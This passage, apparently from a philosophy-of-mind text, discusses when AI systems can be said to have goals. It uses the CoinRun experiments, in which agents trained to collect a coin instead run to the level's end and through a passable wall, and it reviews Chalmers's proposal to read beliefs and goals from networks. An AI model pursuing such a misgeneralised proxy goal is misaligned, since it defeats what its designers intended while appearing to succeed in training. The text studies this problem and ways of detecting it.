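The sceptic can answer that the design stance would do just as well, since we can also predict what each machine will do from its program. The sceptic is right about machines this small. Describing a machine by its reasons saves work only when its program is very long, when nobody knows the program, or when we want to say what several different programs have in common.

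### The agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a case where a system's designers knew exactly what they had trained it for and still predicted its behavior badly. They trained neural networks for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels of CoinRun, the coin-collecting video game described earlier. The reward was 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else, and the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

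The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

A success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but an agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% of them, because it often ran into the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 points may come only from getting stuck or killed less often. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a related gap in Langosco's formal definition, which requires low reward in the new situation but doesn't specify how low.

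We might say that the agents wanted to reach the end of the level, but that could mean they were heading for the wall or just going right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through.

They also looked inside the network, where an actor chooses the moves and a critic estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. With the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running.

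| What we predict from | Coin in the middle | Passable wall, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' purpose | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| A desire for the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| A desire to reach the wall | runs to the wall | stops at the wall |
| A desire to go right | runs past the coin | runs through the wall |
| The critic's estimates | runs to the wall | stops at the wall |
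| *What the agents did* | *usually ran past the coin* | *ran through the wall* |

We predict the same behaviour whether we appeal to the designers' purpose or to a desire for the coin, but we explain failure differently. If we appeal to the purpose, an agent that misses the coin has malfunctioned. If we think the agent wants the coin, we have to attribute a false belief to it, perhaps that coins are always at the end. That belief would explain why it ran past a coin it didn't recognise, but an agent that wanted the coin should have stopped or turned back when it found nothing at the wall.

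A calculation through the whole network would have predicted every move correctly, one screen at a time. But looking at the critic alone led to a wrong prediction, because the critic doesn't choose the finished agent's moves. So a state inside a system can look like a goal without being the goal the system acts on.

"It wants to go right" is the only short description in the table that predicts both results. A sceptic can shorten it further to "it tends to go right". But the agents got there by jumping, waiting and dodging in levels they hadn't seen. This is the variety that Bennett asked for, and it favours the desire. The experiments didn't include a devaluation test, though, so they don't rule out a very flexible habit.

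Langosco and colleagues compared goals with fixed habits in a simpler grid, using Laurent Orseau's statistical method. They constructed example paths and calculated how well each fitted an agent pursuing some square, compared with a device that had a fixed response to whatever was in front of it. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. So a system can look goal-directed even when it completely fails to do what its designers wanted.

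The networks in these experiments were small, each learned a single game, and the agents' mistake was quite easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. In the 2023 paper, an agent learned to find moved coins without receiving any reward information about them.

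The general problem is harder. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose that a coin is worth 10 and has been moved from the end of the level in one level out of a hundred. An agent that always runs safely to the end, and gets 55.5% of the moved coins by accident, earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5.55 = 9.96 on average, which is hard to distinguish from a perfect 10. The paper proposes judging an agent by the situation where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, and proves that this protects against the wrong goal. Our agent would be judged by a level where it misses the coin and so falls short by the full 10.

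### Could we read reasons off the mechanism?

The researchers had to move the coin because they couldn't read the agents' goal from the network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that research into the insides of AI systems should aim to recover their beliefs, goals and degrees of belief. He thinks finding the concepts a system is using isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a system that represents the instruction *not* to kill humans. We also have to know whether the system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

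He imagines a "thought log" that records these attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. A more ambitious version, "reason logging", would add a link wherever one attitude plays a substantial part in forming another.

Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning that he thinks one event can have several good explanations. He accepts that an algorithm will often predict a system better than its beliefs and goals do. But he thinks that we may be unable to follow the algorithm, that following it wouldn't tell us why the system acted, and that it may miss what different systems have in common. The first point is about our limits, and Kim's sceptic could dismiss it. The last is harder to dismiss, because the two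 lever machines that stop at the same press have something in common that neither circuit diagram shows.

The two kinds of description can also correct each other. Researchers changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we should expect if the researchers had changed a belief. But when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. Thinking about beliefs suggested what else to test, and the result showed that the change inside the network was narrower than a change of belief should be.

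Goals are harder to find than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe to detect whether the network represents a black disc on a certain Othello square, because they know where the discs are. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to do the same for goals unless we already know what they are. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a probe trained on those levels could not have learned to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". Researchers would first have to run experiments in which the two goals lead to different actions. They could then try the probe in situations they can't safely stage.

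Another popular method, the sparse auto-encoder, lists active features without anyone choosing them in advance. Researchers used one with 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But Chalmers notes that most such units seem to correspond to concepts at best, and it isn't yet clear how to infer from a concept what the model believes or wants about the bridge.

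Some critics say that AI systems can't have beliefs or desires because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. This makes the project easier to start, but an entry in the log therefore wouldn't settle whether a system has reasons in any sense that a thermostat lacks.

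A log might also need facts from outside the machine, because nobody could tell from the lever machine's circuits alone whether its 0.8 is about food or coins. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the machine's surroundings, or settling for a vaguer description, such as "the stuff that comes out after a press".

Another difficulty with reason logging is that its links show only which attitudes helped to produce which others. In Butterfill's example, Richard's belief that his subordinate is rich helps cause him to do her favours, though her wealth isn't his reason for doing them. A log of his mind would still show the link, and a reader could easily mistake her wealth for his reason.
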